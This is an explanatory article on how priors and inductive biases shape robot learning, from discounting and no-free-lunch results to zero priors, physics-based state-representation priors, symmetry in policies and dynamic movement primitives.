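# Built-in knowledge and the choice of priors in robots that learn from experience and from teachers

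## Why a learning robot has to start with assumptions

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data instead of following a program that an engineer wrote in full. The data may come from the robot's own attempts, from people who show it the task or correct it, or from both. Before any data arrive, the robot's designers have already decided what it can perceive, how it can move, what results it expects from its actions, what counts as success, and how it expects its teachers to behave. Researchers call these assumptions priors. In the strict sense, a prior is the probability distribution over hypotheses that a learner holds before it sees data, but researchers also use the word loosely for anything a learner assumes beforehand.

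Some robots need hundreds of thousands of trials to learn a skill and others need a dozen, partly because they start with different assumptions. A wrong assumption can also prevent a robot from finding the right answer, however much data it collects.

### A tidying robot and the basic terms

When a household robot tidies a living room, the state at any moment includes the position of its arm, the locations of the toys, and whether its gripper is full or empty. The robot's actions change the state. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. A reward function scores states or actions, and so defines what the robot learns to achieve. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return.

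Designers often discount later rewards. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a survey of the field, write the discounted return as

$$J = E\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h R_h\right]$$

where R_h is the reward at step h, γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. Suppose the tidying robot earns 10 points when a toy lands in its proper box and 1 point for picking anything up. A toy that will reach its box five steps from now is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 points if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.5 it is worth 0.3, which is less than the single point on offer for grabbing whatever lies nearest. The designer has changed what the robot will learn to do without touching the reward function. Kober and colleagues point out that engineers have to tune γ by hand, and that small values produce "myopic and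 greedy" policies.

The robot can also learn from a teacher, a person who demonstrates, corrects, compares, rewards or instructs. Here the teacher gives demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task, by putting a few objects away while the robot watches. The robot has to work out which rule the teacher is following. The rules it can represent make up its hypothesis space. If it reasons with probabilities, it starts with a prior over those rules and ends with a posterior, its probabilities after taking the data into account. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each rule's prior by the probability of the observations under that rule, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one.

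Many learning robots never compute a posterior. Training a neural network, for instance, usually produces one set of weights without assigning probabilities to the possible sets. Many other sets would have fitted the data equally well, so something other than fit to the data determined which one training produced.

### Why data alone favour no generalisation

The assumptions a robot needs in order to learn are called an inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined this in 1980 as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances", and Gordon and desJardins start from his definition in their 1995 framework for selecting biases. Mitchell argued that a learner without such a basis cannot generalise.

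Suppose the tidying robot can recognise four things about an object: whether it is red, small, soft and clean. That makes 16 kinds of object. A sorting rule puts each kind in the box or leaves it out, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The teacher puts a small, soft, clean red ball in the box, then a large, hard, dirty red truck, and leaves out a small, soft, clean blue sock. These three examples fit 8,192 of the rules. For each of the thirteen kinds the robot has not seen, 4,096 of those rules put it in the box and 4,096 leave it out. More examples rule out more rules, but the remaining rules still split evenly on every unseen kind, so the examples alone give the robot no reason to prefer either answer. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, draws the same conclusion for a learner that allows every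 possible yes-or-no function.

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the point to every learning algorithm. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) sums up his own results as showing that all algorithms perform equally well when all possible problems get equal weight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) has, as its smallest example, a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. All 128 possible guessing methods have an expected error of exactly one half over the eight possible histories.

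The theorems do not prove that all learning methods deserve equal trust. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving equal weight to all histories amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. Wolpert does not recommend equal weighting either. He uses it to prove things about other weightings, and holds that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept from the theorems that any procedure that takes in only data must have a built-in inductive bias. They add that many standard algorithms take in both data and a model that somebody chose, so one can ask how well the algorithm does relative to that model. For a robot, the designer chooses the model.

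In the toy box example, the designer could allow only rules that join simple conditions with "and", such as "red and small". Each of the four properties can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there would be 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. The same three examples would then rule out every rule except "red", so the robot could sort all thirteen unseen kinds of object. Allowing only "and" rules is a restriction bias, an assumption that excludes some hypotheses altogether.

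It works as long as the teacher's rule is on the list. If the teacher is boxing everything that is red or large, a large blue bear goes into the box and no permitted rule fits any more. According to the textbook, a single mislabelled example can have the same effect. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) identified a basic difficulty of the learning programs of their day, which was that the programs could not learn a concept that their language could not describe. They proposed programs that extend their own language. Misspecification is the general name for cases where the true answer lies outside the hypothesis space, or where the data did not come from the process the learner assumes.

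A preference bias is less strict, because it ranks the hypotheses and lets data overturn the ranking. The textbook's example is a learner that builds decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. These trees can express any of the 65,536 rules, but the learner prefers small trees. After three examples it would answer "red", which takes one question. After the blue bear it would move to "red or large", which takes two. In lecture notes, Riddle (1999) calls the preference bias the more desirable kind and also describes a learner that has both kinds. That learner considers only linear functions, then relies on a particular tuning procedure to pick one.

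*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends much the same approach for today's deep networks, which it calls soft inductive biases. The designer keeps the hypothesis space large enough to include any solution that could describe the data, and builds in a preference for some solutions over others. In terms of probability, a restriction gives a hypothesis a prior of zero, while a preference against it gives it a small prior above zero.

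### Why robots feel this more than software does

Programs that play games or label photographs also need an inductive bias, but they can often make do with a weak one because data are easy to get. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) reports that one program learned Go from scratch in 4.8 million games, and another needed the equivalent of 38 days of real-time play to learn Atari video games. Computers can run many games at once and faster than real time, but a physical robot can't speed up gravity when it needs to learn how its arm falls.

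Kober and colleagues sort the resulting problems into four "curses". One is the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If an engineer divides each dimension of a robot's state into ten levels, three dimensions give 1,000 states and n give 10ⁿ. Their example is a robot arm that paddles a ball on an elastic string. The arm has seven joints and the ball moves in three directions, and each of these ten quantities has a position and a velocity, so the state has 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 dimensions. The motor commands add 7 dimensions of action. With ten levels per dimension, there would be 10²⁰ states. An arm that passed through a thousand new states every second would need about three billion years to visit them all, and it would still not have compared two actions in the same state. Every practical method avoids this exhaustive search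 by assuming something that lets the robot apply experience from one state to others, for instance that nearby states call for similar actions.

The curse of real-world samples is the difficulty of running repeated trials on a physical robot. Hardware wears out and breaks. In a pole-balancing task, somebody has to put the pole back on the robot's hand after each failure. A robot's behaviour also drifts with temperature and wear, so it may be impossible to reproduce the conditions of an earlier experiment. During a fast movement, the robot cannot stop to compute.

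Simulation can only partly replace practice on a real robot, because of the curse of under-modelling and model uncertainty. Small errors in a simulator accumulate until the simulated robot behaves differently from the real one. When the task is to balance a pole, where tiny deviations grow, policies from simulation often do badly on the real machine. Simulation can also make a task look harder than it is. Simulations of a ball-paddling robot, which included friction, air drag and the elasticity of the string, indicated that the contacts between ball and racket would be very hard to control, but on the real robot the pull of the string was enough to keep the system stable.

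The last problem is the curse of goal specification. A table-tennis robot that earns a reward only for winning a match may never win one. If every attempt earns the same score, the robot cannot tell a better policy from a worse one. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, but a learning algorithm may exploit these in ways the designers did not foresee.

Learning from a very large number of trials has sometimes worked. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, trained a network to predict from a single camera's images whether a given motion of the gripper would end in a successful grasp. They collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, or roughly 13,000 a day, using 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. The robots learned to grasp new objects. But a stationary arm over a bin is about the easiest robot to leave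 running unattended, and Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues found it hard to imagine doing the same with a farm of humanoids.

Data collection has grown since then. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data within a year. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg still describes a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. Van der Hoeven's *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* explains that this figure is the time a person would need to read the text on which language models train. The comparison with Scale AI's total, a little over eleven years, is loose because reading time and robot time are different quantities, but the gap is large by any measure. Volume is also only part of the difficulty. Kaelbling's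 *The foundation of efficient robot learning* (2020) stresses that the data have to come from acting in many different real environments, because the situations a general-purpose robot must cope with vary so much.

The other way to cut the number of trials is to assume more. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues reviewed methods that learn within about a dozen trials or a few minutes, fast enough for a robot with a damaged knee to learn to limp. These methods use two strategies: drawing on prior knowledge about the policy, the physics or the expected return, and fitting models during learning that they can query in place of the real robot. All the successful methods in the survey combine both. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues decline to call such methods more data-efficient than those that assume less and use more trials, because they think the two kinds solve different problems.

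### The designer's problem, in the factory and after delivery

If designers must choose assumptions, they need some standard for choosing well. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, state one. The designer should pick the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_{w \in W} V(\pi, w)\,P(w)$$

Here w is a possible world, P(w) is the probability that the robot will be in it, and V(π, w) is the value of running the policy π there. A world includes the state of the surroundings, the robot's objective and the laws that govern how things move. The policy takes as input the full history of what the robot has sensed and done, so "learn this household's habits first, then tidy" counts as a policy.

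Kaelbling had presented the idea earlier in a talk, *Doing for robots what nature did for us* (2020), in which she asked what it would take to build a robot that could make tea in anybody's kitchen. She thinks of herself as a factory that makes robots and has to put a program in each one before it ships. For a given distribution of homes the robot may go to, there is a best program, and how much that program learns depends on the distribution. Finding the program is the hard part, and roboticists disagree about how much of it people should write by hand. When a listener asked about worst cases, Kaelbling agreed that a plain average may be the wrong measure, because doing very well in one house should not make up for burning down another.

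An invented example shows how P(w) affects which policy the designer chooses for the robot. Policy A always sorts toys by colour. It scores 1 in a home where people want that and 0 in a home where they sort by owner. Policy B spends its first day watching and then does whatever the household does, scoring 0.9 in either home. If the designer gives owner-sorting homes a probability of zero, A has the higher expected score, 1 to 0.9. At a probability of 0.2, B is ahead by 0.9 to 0.8, and the two are equal at 0.1. A world with zero probability drops out of the sum, so nothing the robot might do there affects the designer's choice.

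Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez note that a world can contain other agents as long as the designer can model them as following fixed strategies, which may be unknown and partly random. A human teacher who changes her behaviour in response to the robot's does not fit that description.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez distinguish learning "in the factory" from learning "on the job". In the factory, before delivery, engineers tune and train the robot's general abilities, such as telling objects apart, walking on uneven ground, grasping by touch and understanding speech. They can use large datasets and simulators, where crashes do no damage. On the job, the robot learns what it can only learn in that household, including who lives there, where the whisks are and what the family means by "tidy". It has only a few demonstrations and a little practice of its own to learn from, but the problem is smaller.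 At first it only needs to set the table with the everyday blue dishes, and it can extend the skill later.

Learning in the factory and learning after delivery should be measured differently, and Kaelbling complained in her talk that hardly anyone used the right measure for either. She likened factory learning to a compiler that turns a simulator into a policy, so it should be judged by how much computing time it takes and how good the resulting policy is. After delivery every collision counts, so the robot should be judged by its total reward from the first moment, including its early mistakes. An algorithm that does serious damage to the kitchen before reaching an excellent policy scores well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

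A robot that learns in the factory still needs assumptions. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez observe that even methods that aim for as little human design as possible require people to choose the inputs and outputs, the reward function, the learning algorithm and the range of training environments. Whatever the robot leaves the factory with is its prior for learning on the job.

### What a prior of zero does

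An invented example shows how far such a prior can mislead a robot. A teacher puts objects away while the robot watches. The rule could be colour, size or owner, and the teacher is sorting by owner, with occasional mistakes. Each placement the robot sees has a probability of 0.2 if the rule is colour, 0.1 if it is size and 0.9 if it is owner. Given the rule, the placements are independent, so the probability of ten of them is the probability of one raised to the tenth power.

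The designers considered only colour and size. They gave each a prior of 0.5, which left 0 for owner. The table compares the outcome with that of a second robot, whose designers gave owner a prior of 0.001 and colour and size 0.4995 each.

| Rule | Probability of one placement | Probability of all ten | Posterior if the prior on owner is 0 | Posterior if the prior on owner is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
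| Colour | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 99.90% | 0.015% |
| Size | 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.10% | under 0.0001% |
| Owner | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0% | 99.985% |

After ten placements, the first robot gives "colour" a probability of over 99.9%, even though "owner" makes the same data about 3.4 million times more likely, since (0.9 / 0.2)¹⁰ is roughly 3,400,000. More evidence won't help, because the robot gave "owner" a prior probability of zero, and zero times any number is zero. The robot's high confidence doesn't reveal the problem, because the posterior only compares the permitted rules with one another, and colour beats size by 1,024 to 1. Colour gave these observations only one chance in ten million, but that information is lost when Bayes' rule divides by the total. Because the robot is so confident, it has little reason to ask the teacher a question.

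The second robot starts with odds of about 500 to 1 for colour over owner. The fifth placement makes owner more likely, and after ten placements the odds are about 6,800 to 1 for owner. Even a prior of one in a million on owner would have produced odds of nearly 7 to 1 in its favour by then. With these numbers, the robot needs only one or two extra observations for each tenfold cut in the prior, but if the prior is zero, no number of observations is enough. Cromwell's rule therefore reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic, and Dennis Lindley, who named it, would have left a small probability even for the moon being made of green cheese.

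The advice to avoid zero priors is harder to follow in a robot than on paper, because designers can set a prior to zero without writing it down. If the robot's cameras and software record each object's colour and size but not its owner, the robot cannot express the rule "sort by owner", so its prior on that rule is zero, whatever its designers intended.

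## Assumptions built into perception

A colour camera 16 pixels wide and 16 high gives a robot 768 numbers per image, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. To drive across a room, the robot needs about three numbers, two for its position and one for the direction it faces. Its software has to reduce the 768 numbers to these three, which roboticists call a state representation. A designer can program the reduction by hand, but then has to know in advance what matters for each task. Alternatively, the robot can learn the reduction, guided by assumptions the designer supplies.

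Learning directly from pixels often fails because most learning methods assume that similar inputs call for similar actions, and pixel values are a poor measure of similarity. Jonschkowski (2018), in *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge*, took one image from a simulated robot in a room with moving shapes on the floor and walls, and measured how much its pixel values differed from those of other images. Even the closest match differed almost half as much as the image that differed most. The closest matches came from quite different places in the room, and resembled the first image mainly because the moving shapes happened to line up.

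### Five assumptions taken from physics

*State Representation Learning in Robotics* (Jonschkowski and Brock, 2014) proposed five assumptions about how a robot interacts with the physical world and called them robotic priors. The formulas below come from a fuller 2015 version, which Jonschkowski reprinted in his thesis. The robot first explores, mostly at random, and records its images, actions and rewards. It then searches for the mapping from images to states that best fits the assumptions. Four of the five enter the search as loss terms, which are formulas whose value rises as the states depart from the assumption.

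In these formulas, s_t is the state that the mapping assigns to the image at time t, and Δs_t is the change from that state to the next one. The action is a_t and the reward is r_t. E is an average over the robot's records, and a vertical bar restricts the average to the cases that meet the condition after it.

Simplicity is the assumption that only a few properties of the world matter for a given task. The designer imposes it by fixing the number of dimensions in the state, at two for instance, rather than by adding a loss term, which makes it a restriction bias. It fails when the task needs more dimensions than the designer allowed, as when a two-dimensional state has to represent the positions of twenty toys.

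Temporal coherence is the assumption that relevant properties change gradually, as they do when objects have inertia:

$$L_{\text{temp}} = E\left[\lVert \Delta s_t \rVert^2\right]$$

Because each change is squared, one jump of 4 units adds a penalty of 16, while four steps of 1 unit add a total of 4. Switching on a lamp violates the assumption of gradual change if the task depends on the lamp.

Proportionality comes from Newton's second law, under which the same force on the same mass always produces the same acceleration. The robot doesn't know how strong its actions are, so the loss only compares occasions on which it took the same action, and penalises differences in the amount of change:

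$$L_{\text{prop}} = E\left[(\lVert \Delta s_{t_2} \rVert - \lVert \Delta s_{t_1} \rVert)^2 \mid a_{t_1} = a_{t_2}\right]$$

A robot that drives into a wall violates this, since its position stays the same whatever the command.

According to the causality prior, the state and the action together determine the reward. If the same action earned 10 points on one occasion and lost a point on another, the two situations must have differed in something relevant, so their states should lie apart:

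$$L_{\text{caus}} = E\left[e^{-\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2} \mid a_{t_1} = a_{t_2},\; r_{t_1+1} \neq r_{t_2+1}\right]$$

The exponential is 1 when two states coincide and about 0.02 when they are 2 units apart. The assumption fails where two places look alike to the camera. If only one of two identical corridors has a charger at the end, no mapping from the current image can distinguish the corridors.

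Repeatability applies the same idea to what happens next. When the robot takes the same action in similar states, the change should match in direction as well as in size:

$$L_{\text{rep}} = E\left[e^{-\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2}\, \lVert \Delta s_{t_2} - \Delta s_{t_1} \rVert^2 \mid a_{t_1} = a_{t_2}\right]$$

Slipping wheels violate this assumption, because the same command then produces different movements. Jonschkowski relates causality and repeatability to Newton's third law, but they more closely match determinism, which he also mentions.

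The total loss is a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for temporal coherence and causality and 5 for proportionality and repeatability. No term would work well alone. A mapping that gave every image the same state would have a temporal coherence loss of zero, as the review *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also points out. Its proportionality and repeatability losses would be zero too, but its causality loss would be at the maximum of 1. Causality therefore pushes states apart while the other terms pull them together. Repeatability also separates places that earn no reward themselves. If the same action leads to the goal from one place and to a wall from another, the two places can't share a state without raising the loss.

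Because these terms are preference biases, the method can work despite exceptions. In Jonschkowski's experiments, it still found useful states despite walls, ambiguous views and random variation in the actions.

### What the robots learned with them

In the simplest experiment, a simulated robot moved around a square room 45 units wide. It earned 10 points for each step it spent within 15 units of one corner, and lost a point for touching a wall. After the robot had taken 5,000 random actions, the method reduced each of its images from 768 numbers to two. When plotted, the resulting states formed a square that matched the robot's location in the room, although nobody had specified that location mattered. Images from a camera on the ceiling produced an equivalent but blurrier square.

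In a slot-car race, the robot controlled one car while a second car moved at random. A two-dimensional state recorded only the position of the controlled car. A five-dimensional state also included the second car's position, because it sometimes seemed to explain why the robot's car had left the track. The two-dimensional state therefore left out the second car partly because it had so few dimensions.

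In the main test, the robot could turn as well as drive, and the moving shapes were added. The robot alternated between exploring and learning for 7,500 steps, and Jonschkowski ran the experiment ten times. With a learned state of five numbers, the robot averaged about 430 points per 50-step test, equivalent to reaching the corner in seven steps. With raw pixels, it never learned the task and usually spun in place or stood still. Two standard image-compression methods that don't use actions or rewards gave results in between. A robot that received its true position and heading was only about one step faster.

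The distracting shapes were easier to ignore than ordinary clutter, though. Jonschkowski had chosen their colours to match the background in the green and blue channels, so a mapping could remove them by leaving out the red channel. He also tried the method on a real wheeled robot with four webcams, in a room 3.2 metres square with a different colour on each wall, while a person walked about as a distraction. After 2,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, the robot had learned to drive to the chosen corner. He tested it from five starting positions, which is enough to show that the method can work outside a simulator but too few to show how reliably it works.

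### The position-velocity encoder

A single photograph of a swinging pendulum does not show which way it is moving. Jonschkowski, Hafner and colleagues (2017), in *PVEs*, dealt with this by dividing the state into positions and velocities. Their position-velocity encoder uses a neural network to turn each image into a position state of five numbers, and then calculates the velocity state from the last two positions:

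$$s^{(v)}_t = \alpha\left(s^{(p)}_t - s^{(p)}_{t-1}\right)$$

Here α is a scaling factor. The formula is a restriction bias, because training cannot change how velocity relates to position. The preference biases are again loss terms. One penalises the network when random pairs of positions are too similar, and others penalise large changes in position, velocity and speed. The first prevents all states from collapsing into one point. It replaces causality, which did this in the earlier method, so the encoder needs no rewards.

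The team trained encoders for three simulated tasks, on 1,000 sequences of 20 steps each. They measured how accurately a second network could recover the true positions and velocities from the learned states. On a normalised scale, the mean squared error was 0.0003 for the angle of a pendulum and 0.0007 for the position of a cart balancing a pole. For the cup in a ball-in-cup game, it was about 0.06. The robot can jerk the cup from one end of its range to the other in a few steps, which violates the assumption that positions change slowly. Adding a loss term that favours states responsive to the robot's actions helped, but the robot still did not solve the game consistently.

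The restriction also had a drawback, because subtracting one slightly wrong position from another magnifies the error. The error for the cart's velocity was ten times that for its position. The reinforcement learning tests compared the encoder only with an untrained network, so they do not show that it was better than other ways of learning a state.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. The 2015 losses compare moments at which the robot took exactly the same action, but a robot rarely repeats an action exactly when its motor commands vary continuously. *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) rewrote the losses to compare moments with similar actions. *State Representation Learning with Robotic Priors for Partially Observable Environments* (Morik, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019) added a network with memory for cases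 where the current image lacks information the robot needs. According to the 2022 review, the priors work efficiently on simple tasks but have difficulty generalising.

Many current systems start instead from networks already trained on large collections of images or video. *EgoScale* (2026) used between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video and found that a robot's average task score rose consistently with the amount of video. A network can learn from such video that most things move gradually, without anyone writing a loss term for it. Designers still choose the network's structure, which builds in other assumptions.

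### Convolution, objects and symmetry

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This assumes that the network can recognise a feature, such as an edge or the rim of a cup, from a small patch, and that the feature looks the same wherever it appears. A filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high has 75 weights for a colour image. With a separate weight for every pair of input and output, the network would need about 50 million weights to turn a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels into an output map of the same width and height. The second assumption is less accurate with a wide-angle lens, which distorts objects near the edge of the picture.

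Designers of neural networks for robots sometimes add a layer called a spatial softmax, which turns each filter's responses into a single average position in the image. This suits a robot that has to locate one cup, but if there are two identical cups, the average can fall in the empty space between them.

Other networks represent a scene as a list of objects. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how simulated objects move when they collide. They restricted half of the attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input, to combining parts of the same object. They also made the network calculate one shift and one rotation for each object, so it could not predict that an object would bend. This rigidity assumption improved predictions substantially in preliminary experiments, but it would be wrong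 for a towel or scissors. The simulator supplied the outline of every object, whereas a robot would first have to find the outlines in its camera images.

Symmetry assumptions tell a network how its output should change when the scene changes. Suppose a mug stands in front of a robot and the gripper takes its handle at an angle of 20 degrees. If somebody turns the mug by 90 degrees, the gripper should take the handle at 110 degrees. *Canonical Policy* (2025) expresses the requirement as

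$$\pi(h \cdot o) = h \cdot \pi(o)$$

where o is the observation, π is the policy and h is a rotation or a shift. A policy that meets the requirement is equivariant. One demonstration can then cover every direction of the handle, provided the rest of the scene makes no difference to the grasp. The assumption fails if the handle now faces a wall or lies out of the arm's reach. It also fails for a full mug that somebody tips over, unless gravity tips with it.

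Rotating a camera image is equivalent to rotating the scene only if the camera looks straight down. Designers can build a symmetry into the network's equations or train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the demonstrations, as *Pix2Act* (2026) does. Training on transformed copies makes the symmetry only a preference bias, which the network can still violate.

### Whether symmetry still helps as data grow

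Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDuo*, tested whether building in left-right reflection symmetry helps only when data are scarce, since a network with enough examples could learn the symmetry by itself. They trained policies on three simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, with between 50 and 500 demonstrations. Some policies learned from mirrored copies of the demonstrations, and others had the reflection built into the network. The network specified each movement relative to the arm's starting pose in one set-up and relative to its previous pose in the other.

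The table gives the average gain in success rate over the three tasks, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary policy without mirror symmetry. "Few" means 50 or 100 demonstrations, depending on the task, and "many" means 200 or 500.

| Source of the symmetry | Movements relative to | Few | Medium | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored copies | Starting pose | 17.8 | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Mirrored copies | Previous pose | 10.6 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
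| Built into network | Starting pose | 16.5 | 18.9 | 2.4 |
| Built into network | Previous pose | 6.2 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

Zhuang and colleagues published the averages for mirrored copies. The figures for the built-in version come from subtracting their success rates, because they compared that version with a policy that already had rotational symmetry. Unlike the built-in version, the ordinary policy also had the advantage of a pretrained image network.

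When movements were expressed relative to the starting pose, the gain almost disappeared with many demonstrations, even though the ordinary policy still failed about a third of the time. Mirroring slightly hurt performance on two of the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that it creates conflicting examples. If a part could be turned either way, the original may show a clockwise turn while the mirrored copy of a nearly identical scene shows an anticlockwise one. But much of the gain remained when movements were expressed relative to the previous pose. The amount of data that makes a symmetry unnecessary therefore depends on other design choices.

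Zhuang and colleagues also trained a real arm to move a plush toy from right to left, then tested it on the mirrored task. With no demonstrations of the mirrored task, the policy trained with mirrored copies succeeded in 20% of 30 trials and the one with built-in symmetry in none. With five such demonstrations, their success rates rose to 83% and 73%, while the ordinary policy reached 3%. The researchers attribute the built-in version's initial failure to random noise that this type of policy adds while it calculates an action. But the noise is as likely to push an action left as right, so it's not obvious why it should spoil every attempt. The robot's body may have contributed to the failure, since its wrist appears on the wrong side in a mirrored image.

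Brehmer and colleagues had compared the two approaches with far more data, using 400,000 simulated sequences of colliding objects. An ordinary network trained for long enough on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies needed no more original data than an equivariant one. For the same amount of computation, though, the equivariant network had about half the error across a thousandfold range of computation. They measured computation in theoretical operations, and real training times for equal counts could differ by a factor of ten, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reported a growing advantage for equivariant networks in predicting the forces between atoms. Both experiments involved exact symmetry, and neither used a robot's camera or arm.

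Building symmetry into a robot's model does not guarantee better performance. *Eq.Bot* (2025) added symmetry to a pretrained vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot actions, and reported modest but consistent gains. *MIRROR* (2026) compared symmetries designed by people with symmetries a program inferred from the robot's own data. Across four tasks, the inferred symmetries raised the average success rate from 80.5% to 85.1% for a policy that imitates demonstrations, while the hand-designed symmetry lowered it.

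## Assumptions built into movement, and learning that starts from a demonstration

Besides building symmetries into a policy, designers decide what kinds of movement it can produce. They usually write the policy as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the robot learns by searching for the values that bring the highest return. The search is quick when there are few parameters, but the formula may then be unable to produce a good movement. Adding many more lets it produce almost any movement, including many useless ones.

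### The trade-off in choosing a policy's form

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues express the first half of this trade-off as an inequality:

$$J(\pi^*) - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) < \delta$$

J is the expected return, π* is the best possible policy of any form for the task, and θ stands for the parameters of the designer's formula. The left side is the gap between the best return any policy could achieve and the best this formula can achieve. The gap must be smaller than δ, the shortfall the designer is willing to accept. If the best possible policy for clearing a table would score 100 points and the best setting of the formula scores 93, the formula is good enough when δ is 10 but not when δ is 5. Robots rarely need the perfect policy, because small errors in following a path often do no harm. A misspecified hypothesis space, which excludes the best policy, can therefore still be adequate if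 it contains one that is nearly as good.

The trade-off also requires that the robot be able to find good parameter values in a reasonable number of trials. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a hand-designed policy with only four parameters for ball acquisition (getting hold of a ball). Tuning it took 672 trials, under 7% of the 10,000 that an exhaustive search would need with ten levels per parameter.

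A policy formula designed for one task makes the search quick, but the best policy it allows may be much worse than the best possible one. The designers can't measure this gap, because nobody knows how much reward the best possible policy would earn. The formula is also useless for other tasks, so a robot that has learned to grasp a ball has learned nothing about opening a door. A neural network can be used for many tasks, but the robot may not be able to find weights that give a good policy, even if they exist.

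Designers can also shorten the search by giving the robot larger actions. Kober and colleagues give the example of "move forward 5m", where a lower-level program handles accelerating, stopping and correcting errors. A robot would then need four decisions to cross a 20-metre hall, instead of 400 with 5-centimetre actions, but it could no longer stop after three metres.

### Dynamic movement primitives

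In *Learning Attractor Landscapes for Learning Motor Primitives*, Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal (2002) proposed a well-known compromise in which the robot starts with a simple policy that already reaches the goal and learns only how to reshape the path. They tried this on a humanoid robot with 30 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), which learned its skills from a human teacher's demonstrations. Roboticists now call this kind of policy a dynamic movement primitive.

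The primitive has three parts, and the first is an imaginary spring with a damper, which pulls each joint towards its goal. Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics*, write the equations for one joint as

$$\tau \dot{z} = \alpha_z\left(\beta_z (g - y) - z\right) + f(x), \qquad \tau \dot{y} = z$$

Here y is the joint's position, g is the goal and z is the velocity multiplied by τ, which sets the duration of the movement. A dot over a letter means its rate of change. Without the term f(x), the joint would move to the goal. The pull toward the goal grows with the remaining distance, g − y, while the −z term acts as a brake. Setting α_z to four times β_z brings the joint to rest at the goal without swinging past it. With α_z = 20, β_z = 5 and a duration of one second, a joint that starts 40 degrees from its goal has 1.6 degrees left after half a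 second and 0.02 degrees after a full second.

The second part is the forcing term f(x), which gives the movement its shape:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \Psi_i(x)}{\sum_i \Psi_i(x)}\, x, \qquad \Psi_i(x) = e^{-h_i (x - c_i)^2}$$

Each Ψ is a smooth bump that covers one stretch of the movement, centred at c_i with a width set by h_i. The weight w_i determines how hard, and in which direction, the forcing term pushes during that stretch. In the basic version, the robot learns only these weights. A robot with seven joints and ten bumps per joint has 70 weights to learn.

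The third part is the phase x, which replaces the clock. It starts at 1 and decays towards 0:

$$\tau \dot{x} = -\alpha_x x$$

If α_x is 4.6, the phase is 0.1 halfway through the movement and 0.01 at the end. All the joints share one phase, which keeps them synchronized.

To learn from a demonstration, the robot turns the first equation round and calculates what the forcing term would have had to be at each moment:

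$$f_d = \tau^2 \ddot{y}_d - \alpha_z\left(\beta_z (g - y_d) - \tau \dot{y}_d\right)$$

The subscript d marks the demonstrated values, and two dots mean acceleration. At the start of a demonstration, the joint might be at rest, 40 degrees from its goal, and beginning to accelerate at 100 degrees per second squared. The spring alone would accelerate it at 20 × 5 × 40 = 4,000 degrees per second squared. The forcing term therefore has to be −3,900, so early in the movement it mostly counteracts the spring. Because the weights enter the forcing term in a simple sum, linear regression can find the best-fitting values. A single demonstration is enough, as Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026) point out in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*.

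### What the form guarantees and what it rules out

The forcing term contains the phase as a factor, so it fades as the phase approaches zero, and the spring then takes the joint to its goal whatever the weights are. A robot trying random weights may take very odd routes, but each planned movement still ends at g. People can also move the goal or change the speed without new learning. The guarantee is a restriction bias, because it excludes every movement that ends somewhere else. According to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, it also makes learning so much easier that simple optimisers have outperformed more sophisticated reinforcement learning methods on such policies. But it applies only to the planned movement, so the arm itself may still fail to reach the goal if a motor is too weak or something is in the way.

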